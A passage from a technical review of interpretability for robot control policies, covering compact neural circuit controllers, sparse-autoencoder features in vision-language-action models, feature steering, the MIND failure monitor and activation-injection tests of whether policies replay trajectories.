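Here $I$ is the neuron's input, $f$ is a learned function, and $\tau$ and $A$ are constants. The input affects both the level the activity settles at and how quickly it gets there, so the same neuron can react fast in a bend and slowly on a straight road.

An LSTM, a common kind of network with memory, predicted recorded steering best but drove poorly when the researchers disturbed the camera images. The neural circuit policy drove much better under the same disturbances, so its small size did not obviously worsen its closed-loop driving. Lane keeping is a narrow task, though, and these results don't show that a 19-neuron network could handle a junction.

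Bastani and colleagues proved properties of their trees, but nobody has done the same for this controller. The claim that it is readable rests on inspection. IST Austria's *New Deep Learning Models* (2020) reports that the researchers could identify the role of every cell in any driving decision. But *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) warns that even compact networks can spread one behaviour over many entangled neurons.

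Farsang and Grosu (2026), in *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, tried to measure the readability of several types of 19-neuron network on the same task by calculating how closely each neuron's activity followed the network's steering output, which traces the course of the road. The two types they favour both had average correlations of about 0.65 in summer scenes, and 0.69 and 0.77 in winter, while the weakest types scored below 0.4. This is a weak test of interpretability, because a neuron just before the output will often resemble it, and that doesn't explain why the network steers left. Their second measure, how little a saliency map changes when they add noise to the image, tests whether the map is stable but not whether it is right.

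A more basic objection is that a readable controller explains only part of the system if the perception network feeding it is opaque. The 19 neurons receive 32 features from a convolutional network that processes the camera image. According to IST Austria, the whole system has 75,000 trainable parameters, and nearly all of them must belong to the convolutional network. Both parts learn together, so the convolutional network could largely determine the steering angle and leave the control neurons to do little more than smooth it. It could also learn to treat a shadow as the edge of the road, and the control neurons would then steer by the shadow. VIPER's tree for Pong avoids this problem only because its inputs are the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle. Bastani and colleagues consider using such inputs reasonable for safety-critical systems, since most proofs already need a model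 of the world in those terms.

The objection is stronger against neural circuit policies than against trees. If a controller's inputs have names, engineers can prove that it acts correctly whenever those inputs are correct, and can check the inputs separately. The racing drone in *MonoRace* (2026) has a controller with named inputs. The controller is a network with three layers of 64 neurons that receives 24 values, including the drone's speed and the position of the next gate, and outputs four motor commands. After a crash, engineers can compare the gate's recorded position with its real one, even though the controller is not readable. The 32 features in the lane-keeping system have no names, so engineers cannot check them in this way.

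### Inside controllers for legs and rotors

Most small controllers were not built to be read, and a few recent studies have examined them after training. *SleepWalking* (2026) trains robots to walk without cameras, so they have to infer the shape of the ground from sensors in the body. Linear probes on a four-legged robot's controller recovered the controller's own reconstruction of the terrain better than they recovered the real terrain. The probe on the second hidden layer explained 72% of the variation in the reconstructed height map (92% on a humanoid robot), but it predicted the real position of step edges less accurately than always guessing the average would. If such a robot stumbles, it therefore makes sense to check its estimate of the ground first, though the probes don't show how much the legs depend on that estimate.

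Das and colleagues went further and changed the activations while the robots flew. Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, started with a finished policy that flies eight simulated quadrotors to their goals around obstacles. All the drones share the policy, but each runs it separately. At one layer, 30 numbers combine what a drone has observed about itself, its neighbours and the obstacles. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on this layer and selected the features that correlated best with a behaviour such as speed. A second, small policy then learned by reinforcement learning to edit the selected features at every step, while the original policy stayed fixed:

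$$z_j' = m_j z_j + c_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, and the small policy recomputes the factor $m_j$ and the offset $c_j$ from the current situation. They tested this on three new tasks: following a set speed profile, flying in square formations of four, and staying out of view of surveillance cameras. The table gives the average error, or the number of camera sightings, over 1,000 simulated environments, with the share of collision-free flights in brackets.

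| Task | Original policy | Offsets only | Factors and offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed error (m/s) | 0.322 (99.0%) | 0.129 (80.6%) | 0.085 (98.7%) |
| Formation error | 0.280 (99.5%) | 0.096 (76.4%) | 0.086 (98.5%) |
| Camera sightings | 3,597 (99.1%) | 1,261 (45.8%) | 1,151 (96.5%) |

Retraining the original policy for formation flight did worse, with an error of 0.199 and 93.5% of flights free of collisions. Editing all 30 numbers directly, without the autoencoder, raised the error to 0.797. Passing the activations through the autoencoder without edits changed almost nothing, so the improvement came from the edits. Das and colleagues also ran the formation task on four real quadrotors, which stayed together around obstacles, but they report no error figures for these flights and give no guarantee of safety.

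The researchers measured the effect in complete closed-loop flights, so this is strong evidence that the edited activations control the flight, but it is weaker evidence about what the features represent. The original policy had never encountered cameras and received no information about them, so its features can't have represented camera avoidance. The small policy received the distances to the camera zones and learned to use the original policy's features as controls. The features edited to change speed and formation could also work as controls without representing speed or formation. Editing an equal number of randomly chosen features would help to settle this, but the researchers did not run that comparison.

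### Use a readable model or explain the best one?

Cynthia Rudin argued in a 2019 article, which Lechner and colleagues cite, that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Her main reason is that an explanation made afterwards must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, people could use it and discard the model. VIPER is consistent with this argument, because the tree that imitates the network also replaces it.

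The case for explaining the best-performing model afterwards is that performance is part of safety, so a readable policy that overlooks more pedestrians is not the safer choice. No decision tree small enough to read can find a pedestrian in a point cloud, and nothing like VIPER's trees can follow a written instruction to put the soup in the basket. Replacing a policy also has drawbacks. Das and colleagues point out that even fine-tuning can make a policy worse at what it already does well, and that developers must then validate it again.

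For controllers with a few named inputs, the evidence favours Rudin's case for readable models. VIPER's trees lost little or no performance, and the solver found a fault that had not shown up in 50 perfect games. For perception and for VLAs, no readable model has comparable ability, so explaining the network afterwards is the only option. Developers face a harder decision about where to put the boundary between the readable and unreadable parts, because passing everything through a few named quantities makes a system easier to check but discards whatever those quantities leave out.

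The choice also affects how easily engineers can find causal confusion. If VIPER distilled the network that brakes when the light is on into a small decision tree, the tree would probably copy the mistake, but an engineer could read the rule and delete it. A VLA that made the same mistake would have no single rule to read, and engineers would probably start looking for the mistake only after a rollout failed.

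## Features inside robot policies: finding, naming and testing them

A VLA has no single rule that researchers can read, so they look inside it for features. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations that ideally corresponds to one concept, such as the gripper being about to close. The further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the feature is active. If researchers could find such features and name them correctly, engineers could follow what a policy computes during an attempt and see where a failed attempt went wrong.

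### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

The usual explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things is superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers but has to represent three quantities: the gripper closing, the arm descending and the bowl being near. The network can use three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the gripper is closing, the activation lies along the first direction and measures −0.5 along each of the others, which a ReLU turns into zero. If two quantities are present, each measures 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works only when few quantities are present at once.

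A sparse autoencoder relies on this sparsity to recover the separate directions. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into $m$ feature strengths $a_i$, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i(x)\,u_i$$

Each $u_i$ is the direction of one feature and has length one. Training minimises the loss

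$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i(x)$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and the second penalises features for firing, so fewer fire when $\lambda$ is larger. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the strongest few dozen features. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) rewrites OpenVLA's activations of 4,096 numbers in terms of 16,384 features, of which about 50 fire at a time. Training uses no labels, so researchers still have to work out what each feature means.

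### What a name has to survive

A feature named "gripper about to close" should pass three tests. It should fire when the gripper is about to close and rarely at other times. This pattern should hold in episodes that weren't used to choose the name, because among thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. Finally, steering the feature should make the gripper close.

Passing the steering test isn't enough by itself to show what a feature represents. In the study by Das and colleagues, the drones avoided cameras through features that cannot have represented cameras.

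### Neurons for speed and height

The first study to steer VLAs used neurons instead of a sparse autoencoder. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) used the fact that each feedforward layer of a transformer outputs a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activity of neuron $i$, and the vector $w_i$ makes some tokens in the model's vocabulary more probable. A neuron whose vector makes words like "quick" and "rapid" more probable would count as a "fast" neuron. In a sample of neurons from π0, the predecessor of π0.5, such word patterns were about as common after robot training as before it.

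Häon and colleagues steered OpenVLA by fixing 10 or 20 of its neurons at a constant activity during ten long LIBERO tasks. The arm moved 27.73% further on average when they fixed "fast" neurons than when they fixed "slow" ones, although the effect ranged from about zero to very large between settings. This compares two interventions with each other, so it doesn't show how much either one changed the arm's normal motion. For "up" neurons, intervening only in the early layers had little effect, while intervening only in the late layers had nearly the full effect.

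Häon and colleagues also trained π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs motion as tokens, on a UR5 robot arm. The demonstrations varied in speed or in how high the arm lifted a toy, but the instructions never mentioned these differences. They report that they could steer the physical arm too. However, the neurons' names came from the vocabulary, so these experiments test steering but don't show when the neurons normally fire.

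### Features for hovering, carrying and other events

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, named features by looking at the episodes that activated them. They inspected 120 random features from π0.5 and OpenVLA and judged that 95 consistently matched a recognisable event or scene.

One feature in π0.5 fired when the gripper was above an object, just before the grasp. When Swann and colleagues added its direction to the activations from the tenth step on, the arm moved to the object and hovered there without picking it up. Another feature fired while the arm carried an object. Steering it made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, in one case pushing the basket aside. Both results fit the features' names well, but each comes from only three tasks, and the researchers describe the movements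 rather than report a success rate.

Inspecting thousands of features by hand is impractical. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, start from the robot's movement instead. Their program picks the fewest points on the gripper's path that, when joined by straight lines, reproduce the path within a set error. These points tend to fall where the motion changes, for example at a grasp. The program groups similar points from different attempts into events, then scores every feature by how closely its activity around each event resembles a brief pulse, a step up or a step down. The method misses events that don't change the gripper's path, such as an object slipping.

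Before testing single features, Jin and colleagues checked whether a policy still works when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activation. OpenVLA normally succeeded in 68.0% of attempts. It never succeeded with the reconstruction at a middle layer, even though the reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variance, and it succeeded in 34.8% of attempts with the reconstruction at the last layer. π0.5 succeeded in more than 95% of attempts at every layer they tried.

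Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models output motion. OpenVLA chooses seven tokens per action, each from 256 possible values, so a small error can select the wrong value. These mistakes build up until the arm stops, and it then stays still because the camera image no longer changes. π0.5 outputs continuous motion, which is less sensitive to small errors.

To edit a feature without adding the reconstruction error, they change its strength in the code $z$ to get $z'$ and add only the resulting difference to the activation $h$:

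$$h' = h + \mathrm{Dec}(z') - \mathrm{Dec}(z)$$

In OpenVLA, editing single event-related features lowered the success rate. In π0.5, the vision-language part barely responded to such edits, while the action expert failed under edits to almost any highly ranked feature. A failure in the action expert is therefore weak evidence that a feature has been named correctly. Even in OpenVLA, a lower success rate shows that a feature affects performance, but not that its name is correct.

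### Observers that read and correct one quantity

If researchers already know which quantity they care about, they can skip the search for features. Buurmeijer and colleagues did this in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* by training a linear probe, which they call an observer, to read a quantity $\hat{\xi}$ from the activation $x$. If the reading exceeds a limit $\xi_{\max}$, a controller adds the smallest change $u$ that brings it back to the limit:

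$$\hat{\xi} = W^\top x + b, \qquad u = (\xi_{\max} - \hat{\xi})\,\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert^2}$$

A matching rule handles a lower limit, and the controller does nothing while the reading is in range. The table gives the share of rollouts in which π0.5 made the preferred choice. The wine bottle task was run in simulation, with 100 rollouts per method, and the other tasks were run on a real robot, with 50.

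| Preferred choice | Unmodified | Changed instruction | Häon's neurons | Observer and controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold wine bottle at its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Hold coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Banana, not metal fork, for the blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Glass, not plastic, bowl for the oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

These are the strongest steering results on physical robots among these studies, and the method adds only about 1% to computing time. But clipping the motor commands also worked well for simple limits on how high the arm lifts an object. Internal steering is probably more useful for choices that are hard to express as a limit on motion.

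Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted the observers to earlier rollouts of the unmodified policy, so the results don't show that they would work on a new task. The direction that separates a banana from a fork doesn't necessarily represent safety, and the researchers stress that their method doesn't guarantee safety.

### MIND: names with a pass mark

Ahmed and colleagues apply all three tests in a method called MIND. They train the sparse autoencoder on each token separately and fix a list of concepts before looking at any features. State concepts describe the present, such as "bowl grasped", and decision concepts describe the action about to happen, such as "gripper closing next". For simulated tasks, the simulator labels each frame with the concepts that are true of it.

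Let $F_i$ be the cases in which feature $i$ fires and $X_c$ those in which concept $c$ is true. Precision is the share of firings for which the concept is true, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences that the feature catches:

$$P_i(c) = \frac{|F_i \cap X_c|}{|F_i|}, \qquad R_i(c) = \frac{|F_i \cap X_c|}{|X_c|}$$

A feature gets a name only if it fires at least 50 times, with precision of at least 0.9 and recall of at least 0.05. If several concepts qualify, the feature is named after the one with the highest recall. For example, suppose the data contains 500 cases where the gripper is about to close, and a feature fires 100 times, 95 of them in those cases. Its precision is 0.95 and its recall is 0.19, so it qualifies for a name.

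The name then has to meet the same thresholds on held-out episodes. The feature must also fire in at least five of those episodes, and no single episode can account for more than half of the firings. For OpenVLA, the held-out episodes included new starting positions and a task that was new to every part of MIND.

In each of three LIBERO task sets, 15 to 31 decision features and 13 to 28 state features kept their names at the new starting positions. Under the same rule, none of OpenVLA's neurons got a name, and neither did any features from an untrained copy of the model. This doesn't contradict Häon and colleagues, because MIND's concepts cover the direction of movement but not its speed.

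To test steering, Ahmed and colleagues clamped one feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded strength while OpenVLA worked on the unseen task. In twelve of fourteen cases, the share of steps in the named direction rose from between 0.00 and 0.25 to between 0.92 and 1.00. In the other two, both downward movements, it rose from about 0.35 to 0.68 and 0.54. Clamping other features or random directions never raised the share by more than 0.08.

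The fourteen cases cover seven motions, because several appear in more than one task set. When no feature had a valid name for a motion, the researchers clamped the best match, so some cases test a feature that had failed the naming rule. The controls still make the results good evidence that OpenVLA acts through these directions.

In π0.5, clamping moved the arm along the named axis but in the wrong direction. Clamping the feature named for forward movement (the positive x direction) lowered the share of forward steps from 0.36 to 0.06. Probes trained on labels also pointed the wrong way, so Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the reversal comes from how π0.5 encodes its actions rather than from a naming error. The feature can still help predict what the model is about to do, but it fails the steering test as usually stated.

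### A failure alarm whose score splits exactly

MIND also uses the named features to detect failures. For each feature, it records whether the feature is on, how much of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames it was on, and how often it has recently switched on or off. A linear formula combines these numbers, $z_t$, into a failure score:

$$s_t = w^\top z_t + w_0$$

Ahmed and colleagues fit the weights $w$ to distinguish frames of successful attempts from frames recorded after an attempt had gone wrong. The alarm sounds when the score stays above a threshold for three frames. Because the formula is linear, the difference from the average score $\bar{s}$ of successful attempts splits exactly into one term per number:

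$$s_t - \bar{s} = \sum_j w_j\,(z_{t,j} - \bar{z}_j)$$

Adding up the terms for all features with the same name gives that concept's contribution to the alarm.

A robot that should put a black bowl on a plate closes its gripper short of the bowl. An observer can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that in successful attempts "gripper closing next", with a weight of 4, is on in 10% of the last 16 frames, and "bowl grasped", with a weight of −3, is on in 50%. In the failed attempt, the shares are 60% and 0%. The first concept adds 4 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 2.0 to the score and the second adds −3 × (0 − 0.5) = 1.5, which puts the score 3.5 above normal.

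Meanwhile, the "gripper near bowl" feature has stayed off. It would presumably have turned on if the policy had misjudged the bowl's position, so MIND reports an early decision to close the gripper.

This diagnosis depends on a feature not firing, which is weak evidence because the naming rule allows a feature to miss 95% of a concept's occurrences. The feature may just have missed this one. The diagnosis is more convincing if several features named for the same concept all stay off.

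In a recorded failure on the bowl task, the alarm went off 32 steps after the attempt had gone wrong. The largest share of the evidence, 32%, came from features that are active in every ordinary frame but were inactive here, which indicates that something was unusual without identifying it. The decision to close the gripper contributed another 30%.

Ahmed and colleagues compared MIND with a monitor that uses the full, or dense, activation. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a failed attempt scores higher than a successful one. For π0.5 in simulation, the AUROC was 0.991 for MIND and 0.988 for the dense monitor. MIND caught 99% of failures and the dense monitor 95%, with false alarms on 3% and 6% of successful attempts, respectively. There were only 88 successful attempts, so the monitors differed by just two or three false alarms. The uncertainty ranges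 of the two AUROC values also overlap almost completely.

The π0.5 result also came from a monitor built from decision trees, so the exact split doesn't apply to it. On OpenVLA, the linear alarm scored 1.00, 0.89 and 0.92 on the three task sets, and the dense monitor scored 1.00, 0.91 and 0.92. Restricting the alarm to named features therefore lowered the score by at most 0.02.

On a real robot, the main version of MIND scored 0.70 and 0.60 on two tasks, and both uncertainty ranges included 0.5, the score expected by chance. Operators had stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, which left little of the failure to detect.

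A language model then turns MIND's record into a written diagnosis. It correctly identified the type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, while a simple rule applied to the same record got 16 right. The split shows exactly which features raised the score, but that usually wasn't enough to identify the type of failure.

### Are the features general or memorised?

A general feature, such as one for grasping, activates across many scenes, while a memorised one is specific to a few episodes or a single scene. Swann and colleagues classified most features as memorised. General features made up 2.6% of the total in π0.5 trained on LIBERO and 0.45% in OpenVLA. The highest share of general features was 10.8%, in π0.5 trained on DROID, a varied dataset of real robot demonstrations.

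They had labelled 30 features by hand for each dataset and fitted a formula to classify the rest. For LIBERO it is

$$P(\text{general}) = \sigma(-4.20 + 1.89\,o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,p - 0.36\,r)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. The variable $c$ is the share of episodes in which the feature fires, and $o$ is how many times it switches on in each of those episodes. The variable $p$ is its average peak strength, and $r$ is the share of the episode it stays on each time.

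Without the last two terms, the formula gives a probability of 0.80 to a feature that switches on twice in every episode and 0.38 to one that switches on once per episode. A feature for an event that happens once per attempt, such as completing the task, may therefore count as memorised even if it switches on in every scene. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that the formula misclassifies some general features and recommend comparing shares between models instead of relying on the absolute numbers.

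Ahmed and colleagues argue that the low shares of general features result from the method Swann and colleagues used. Swann and colleagues averaged all the tokens of a frame into one vector before training the autoencoder, which mixes the scene, the instruction and the upcoming action. Averaging also causes problems when researchers put the result back into a running policy. Swann and colleagues named features by inspection, and they used held-out episodes to check the ones they labelled as general, but they did this by eye and without fixed thresholds for precision and recall. Using separate tokens and a fixed naming rule, Ahmed and colleagues report many general features.

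The criticism of averaging is plausible, but MIND's results support it less than expected. In each OpenVLA task set, fewer than 60 of 16,384 features kept their names. That is under 0.4%, no higher than the earlier figure of 0.45%. The comparison is rough because a feature can be general without matching anything on MIND's list.

The MIND monitor for π0.5 used 4,425 named features, which covered only 31 concepts. In simulation, the researchers tested those names on new arrangements of objects in the same tasks, so a feature that responded only to one task's scene could still have passed.

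In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) used the four statistics from Swann's formula and three more that measure how well a feature predicts the future. For π0.5 on LIBERO, they classified 64.1% of the features in the visual part and 44.4% in the action part as memorised, compared with Swann's 97.4% for the vision-language part. For another model, X-VLA, the figures were 99.4% and 36.5%. They describe their labels as weak.

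VLAs have some general features, since the hovering feature worked in several tasks and some of the names MIND gave to features still fit on an unseen task. How common such features are is unknown, because the estimates depend heavily on the method. A direct test would be to train two autoencoders on the same activations, one with averaging and one without, and classify both sets of features by the same rule. MIND's ablations did not include this comparison.

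### Variables that need more than one direction

Some features that look memorised may be fragments of a larger feature. A gripper's position varies in three dimensions, but each feature in a sparse autoencoder has a single direction, so the autoencoder tends to cover the range of positions with several features, one for each region. A feature for one corner of the table would fire in few episodes, and a classifier could easily mislabel it as memorised from those episodes.

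*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes an autoencoder that gives each feature a block of directions, usually three:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g} z_g D_g$$

The three numbers in $z_g$ locate the activation within the block $D_g$, which is on or off as a whole. The length of $z_g$ shows how strongly the feature is present, and its direction shows which version of the concept it is, such as which way the gripper is facing. In one model, a single block captured both sides of a gripper as it opened and closed, while the ordinary autoencoder used a separate feature for each side.

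In a closed-loop test, the researchers told a robot to pick up one object while editing features inside its policy to steer it towards another. When they edited blocks, the robot went for the other object in all 60 trials and put it in the basket in 93.3%. When they edited ordinary features, the figures were 88.3% and 75.0%. Both methods edited two or three features on average, but each block contains three numbers, so the block edits could change more numbers.

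Blocks did worse, however, when the researchers edited image tokens. They reproduced 84.6% of the intended change on new scenes, compared with 97.3% for ordinary features, although the ordinary method needed nearly twice as many features.

The same researchers tested a feature by changing the training data. The feature, a block in π0.5, was active when the robot recovered from a failed grasp. They trained a new policy without learning from the action sequences in which this block was active, which made up 1.38% of the training tokens. When they closed the gripper too early by hand, the new policy took 12.9 seconds to reopen it, and the unmodified policy took 3.1 seconds. (The paper's text gives 14.3 and 1.9 seconds for what seems to be the same test.) The new policy still completed all 20 ordinary attempts. This supports the feature's name in a way that steering can't, because the feature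 picked out the examples from which the policy had learned to recover.

### When to steer

A fixed direction also contains no information about timing. MIND's alarm used a record of when features were on, and removing that record lowered AUROC by 0.08 on one OpenVLA task set and 0.13 on another. *SteerAct* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses timing to decide when to steer.

For each task, their program needs 24 attempts with known outcomes. It measures a feature's strength at three moments and records the order of the values, for example low, high, middle. It then counts how often each of the six possible orders occurs, which gives a profile of the feature's activity over time. The program selects the feature whose profiles differ most between successes and failures. During a new attempt, it steers only if it has enough evidence and the profile looks more like those of failed attempts. It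 chooses the change that should bring the profile closest to those of successful attempts.

With π0.5, average success on nine simulated two-arm tasks rose from 69.0% to 77.7%, compared with 71.4% for a method based on Swann's. On three real-robot tasks, with 90 attempts per method, success rose from 31.1% to 52.2%. Swann's method reached 40.0%, and the difference between the two methods on these tasks could be due to chance.

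On another set of simulated tasks, steering raised the success rate from 23.6% to 36.1%. When Zhou and colleagues removed both conditions for steering, the rate fell to 22.4%, slightly below that of the unsteered policy. Steering the right feature at the wrong time can therefore cancel the benefit. The program chose features only for their link to success, so the gains show that a feature can be useful for control even if nobody knows what it represents.

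## Does a robot follow its instruction or replay a movement?

When π0.5 puts the soup in the basket, it may have found the soup in the camera image, or it may have repeated a path to where the soup stood in the training demonstrations. In the standard LIBERO tasks the soup is still in that place, so either method would produce the same movement and the same high score. Moving the soup distinguishes the two methods, because a policy that only replays a path will miss it.

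### Where the arm goes when the object has moved

Zhou and colleagues found that moving the objects cut the success rate of OpenVLA and π0 to zero, while π0.5 reached at most 38% on any set of tasks. Success rates don't show where the arm went when it failed, so Zhang and colleagues recorded where the gripper first closed. In their tests of five VLAs other than π0.5, the gripper closed at the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 attempts.

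Either the scene or the instruction could have sent the arm there. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues kept the scene the same but asked for a different object, which had stood somewhere else in its own demonstrations. TurboVLA and OpenVLA-OFT (a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous motion) always went to the place used in the scene's usual task, and SmolVLA, a small VLA, did so in 167 of 200 attempts. π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 instead went to where the newly requested object had stood in training, in 197, 191 and 157 of 200 attempts respectively. The instruction does affect where these three models go, but mostly by selecting a place learned in training.

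In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) conclude that the instruction selects a familiar movement and vision then adjusts it. They classified 381 attempts by π0.5 with altered scenes or instructions. In 69% of them, the arm followed the original task's movement, the movement of another training task, or a mixture. It moved without a coherent path in only 4%. When they shifted the target by 10 centimetres, the arm followed it. In nine attempts they swapped two objects and also shifted them, and the arm tracked the wrong object to its shifted position. A replay of fixed coordinates would have missed that position.

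### Copying activations from one task into another

Steering a single feature can't show whether a policy is directing the arm to an object or to a location. In the demonstrations, the soup is always in the same place, so a feature that is active when the arm moves toward the soup could represent either the soup or its location. Steering the feature would send the arm to the same spot in both cases. Grant and colleagues therefore used a form of activation patching that replaces whole layers of activations at once.

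Wulff and Cangelosi used the ordinary form. They ran a VLA once with the correct ("clean") instruction and once with an altered ("corrupt") one, then repeated the altered run with the clean run's activation $a_\ell$ copied in at layer $\ell$. The effect of the layer is the resulting change in some measure $\mathcal{M}$ of the output:

$$\mathrm{AcP}(\ell) = \mathcal{M}\big(a_\ell \leftarrow a_\ell^{\text{clean}}\big) - \mathcal{M}\big(a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}\big)$$

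If $\mathcal{M}$ is the error of the predicted motion, and copying layer 3 reduces it from 0.30 to 0.22, the effect is −0.08. This means layer 3 carried part of what the altered instruction had changed.

Grant and colleagues extended this to complete rollouts. They recorded the activations $H$ while a policy carried out task A. Then they gave the policy the scene and instruction of task B, and at every time step $t$ they overwrote the activations of chosen layers with the recorded ones:

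$$H_t^{B,(\ell)} \leftarrow H_t^{A,(\ell)}, \qquad \ell \in \mathcal{L}_{\text{inject}}$$

They reasoned that a policy with a concept of the task should adapt it to the current scene, while one that replays coordinates should follow the path from task A, whatever is on the table. They overwrote all 50 action tokens in the last two of the 18 layers in π0.5's action expert.

### How often the recorded task won

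To score a step, Grant and colleagues compared the action $a_t^{\text{inj}}$ under injection with the actions the policy takes in ordinary runs of A and B. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones:

$$\Delta_t = \cos\big(a_t^{\text{inj}}, a_t^{A}\big) - \cos\big(a_t^{\text{inj}}, a_t^{B}\big), \qquad \mathrm{OR} = \Pr\big[\Delta_t > 0.05 \,\big|\, |\Delta_t| > 0.05\big]$$

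The override rate OR is the share of steps, excluding near-ties, that resemble A more than B. Suppose task A requires a movement to the right, (1, 0), and task B a movement forwards, (0, 1). If the arm moves by (0.8, 0.6), the similarities are 0.8 and 0.6, so $\Delta_t$ is 0.2 and the step counts as an override. If it moves by (0.72, 0.69), $\Delta_t$ is only 0.03, so the step is excluded as a near-tie.

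The table shows the results for the five VLAs. The last two columns include ties, and the final one compares the gripper's velocity instead of the model's action output.

| Model | Episodes | Success at task B | Override, no ties | Override with ties | With ties, by velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% | – |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% | – |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0% | 99.8% | 39.5% | 52.8% |
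| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0% | 57.0% | – | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% | – |

Of the three highest rates, only π0.5's stays the same when ties are counted. For X-VLA, 60% of the steps were ties, so its 99.8% rate describes only the other 40%. The rate for GR00T N1.5, an earlier version of Nvidia's model, drops from 57.0% to 6.7% when the comparison uses velocity.

A meaningless movement should score about 50%, since it is as likely to resemble A as B. When Grant and colleagues injected random directions of the same size into π0.5, the rate was 45.5% over 200 episodes. SmolVLA's 52.1% is close to 50% only because it averages two different experiments, injection into the action expert (78.6%) and injection into the vision-language part (25.6%). GR00T's figure also covers a wide range, from 85.6% on one set of tasks to 33.3% on another.

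ACT, the small policy without language, was meant as a control. Injection at the chosen point did not change its actions at all, so we can learn nothing about the other models from this test.

The override rate is also a lenient measure of replay. When Grant and colleagues injected the recorded steps into π0.5 in random order, the rate was still 87%, compared with 100% in the right order. In a stricter comparison of whole paths, π0.5 came closer to A's path in 90.7% of episodes on the Goal tasks and 86.4% on the Spatial tasks, but in only 45.8% of 24 episodes on longer tasks. They attribute the last figure to differences in path length.

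### Why π0.5 could hardly have done anything else

The 99.6% is less informative than it seems. The last layer of π0.5's action expert determines each of the small corrections that turn random noise $\epsilon$ into an action. If somebody overwrites that layer at every action token, the corrections are the ones from task A, and the final action is

$$a^{\text{inj}} = a^{A} + \big(\epsilon^{B} - \epsilon^{A}\big)$$

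This formula does not depend on the scene of task B. Grant and colleagues give it in an appendix on their robot experiments and report that reusing A's noise reproduces A's action exactly.

Injecting the last layer would replay the movement even in a policy that had located the soup visually, because that layer would already hold a finished movement. So the result shows that π0.5's last layers hold a movement command, but not how the model computed it. Whole-layer injection can distinguish the two explanations only if it happens early enough for the remaining layers to combine the copied goal with the new scene.

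The same problem affects comparisons between models. Grant and colleagues suggest that SmolVLA resists injection because its action expert repeatedly draws information from the vision-language part. However, their method replaced only part of each layer's output in SmolVLA, so a weaker intervention might explain the lower rate.

Another common objection to injection, that it produces unnatural activations, is weaker here. The injected activations are unusual for the scene, and at one of the two layers only 0.4% of them fell within the range that covers 95% of natural activations. But random directions are at least as unusual, and injecting them threw the arm off course without making it perform task A.

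### A real arm and a displaced block

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, with a version of π0.5 that they had fine-tuned on seven tabletop tasks. One task was to put a soft toy in a bowl and another was to stack a grey block on a blue one. They injected each of these two tasks while the instruction asked for the other, this time reusing the recorded noise.

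With injection, the arm stacked the blocks in all 26 attempts when told to move the toy. When told to stack the blocks, it moved the toy in 18 of 26 attempts. In the other eight, it also reached for the toy, but the gripper failed to hold it. Without injection, the arm never performed the wrong task in 49 attempts, and with random directions it did so once in 48.

Then they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. In all 50 attempts, the injected arm went to the old position and closed its gripper on empty air or whichever block was in the way. When they swapped two blocks, it stacked them smoothly in the wrong order.

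The formula predicts all of this, because the arm was executing recorded commands. The result without injection is more revealing, because the arm reached for the displaced object, which shows that in ordinary operation this policy did use its cameras to correct for a shift of that size. The hardware results cover only one model and one pair of tasks, so they can't show how other VLAs would behave.

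### Missing and contradictory instructions

A simpler test of whether a policy needs its instruction is to remove it. The table shows success rates from Grant and colleagues' tests on LIBERO, with the correct instruction and with an empty one. All ten tasks in the Goal set share one scene, so the image doesn't reveal which task the robot should do. In the Object and Spatial sets, the arrangement of objects often reveals the task.

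| Model | Object | Spatial | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
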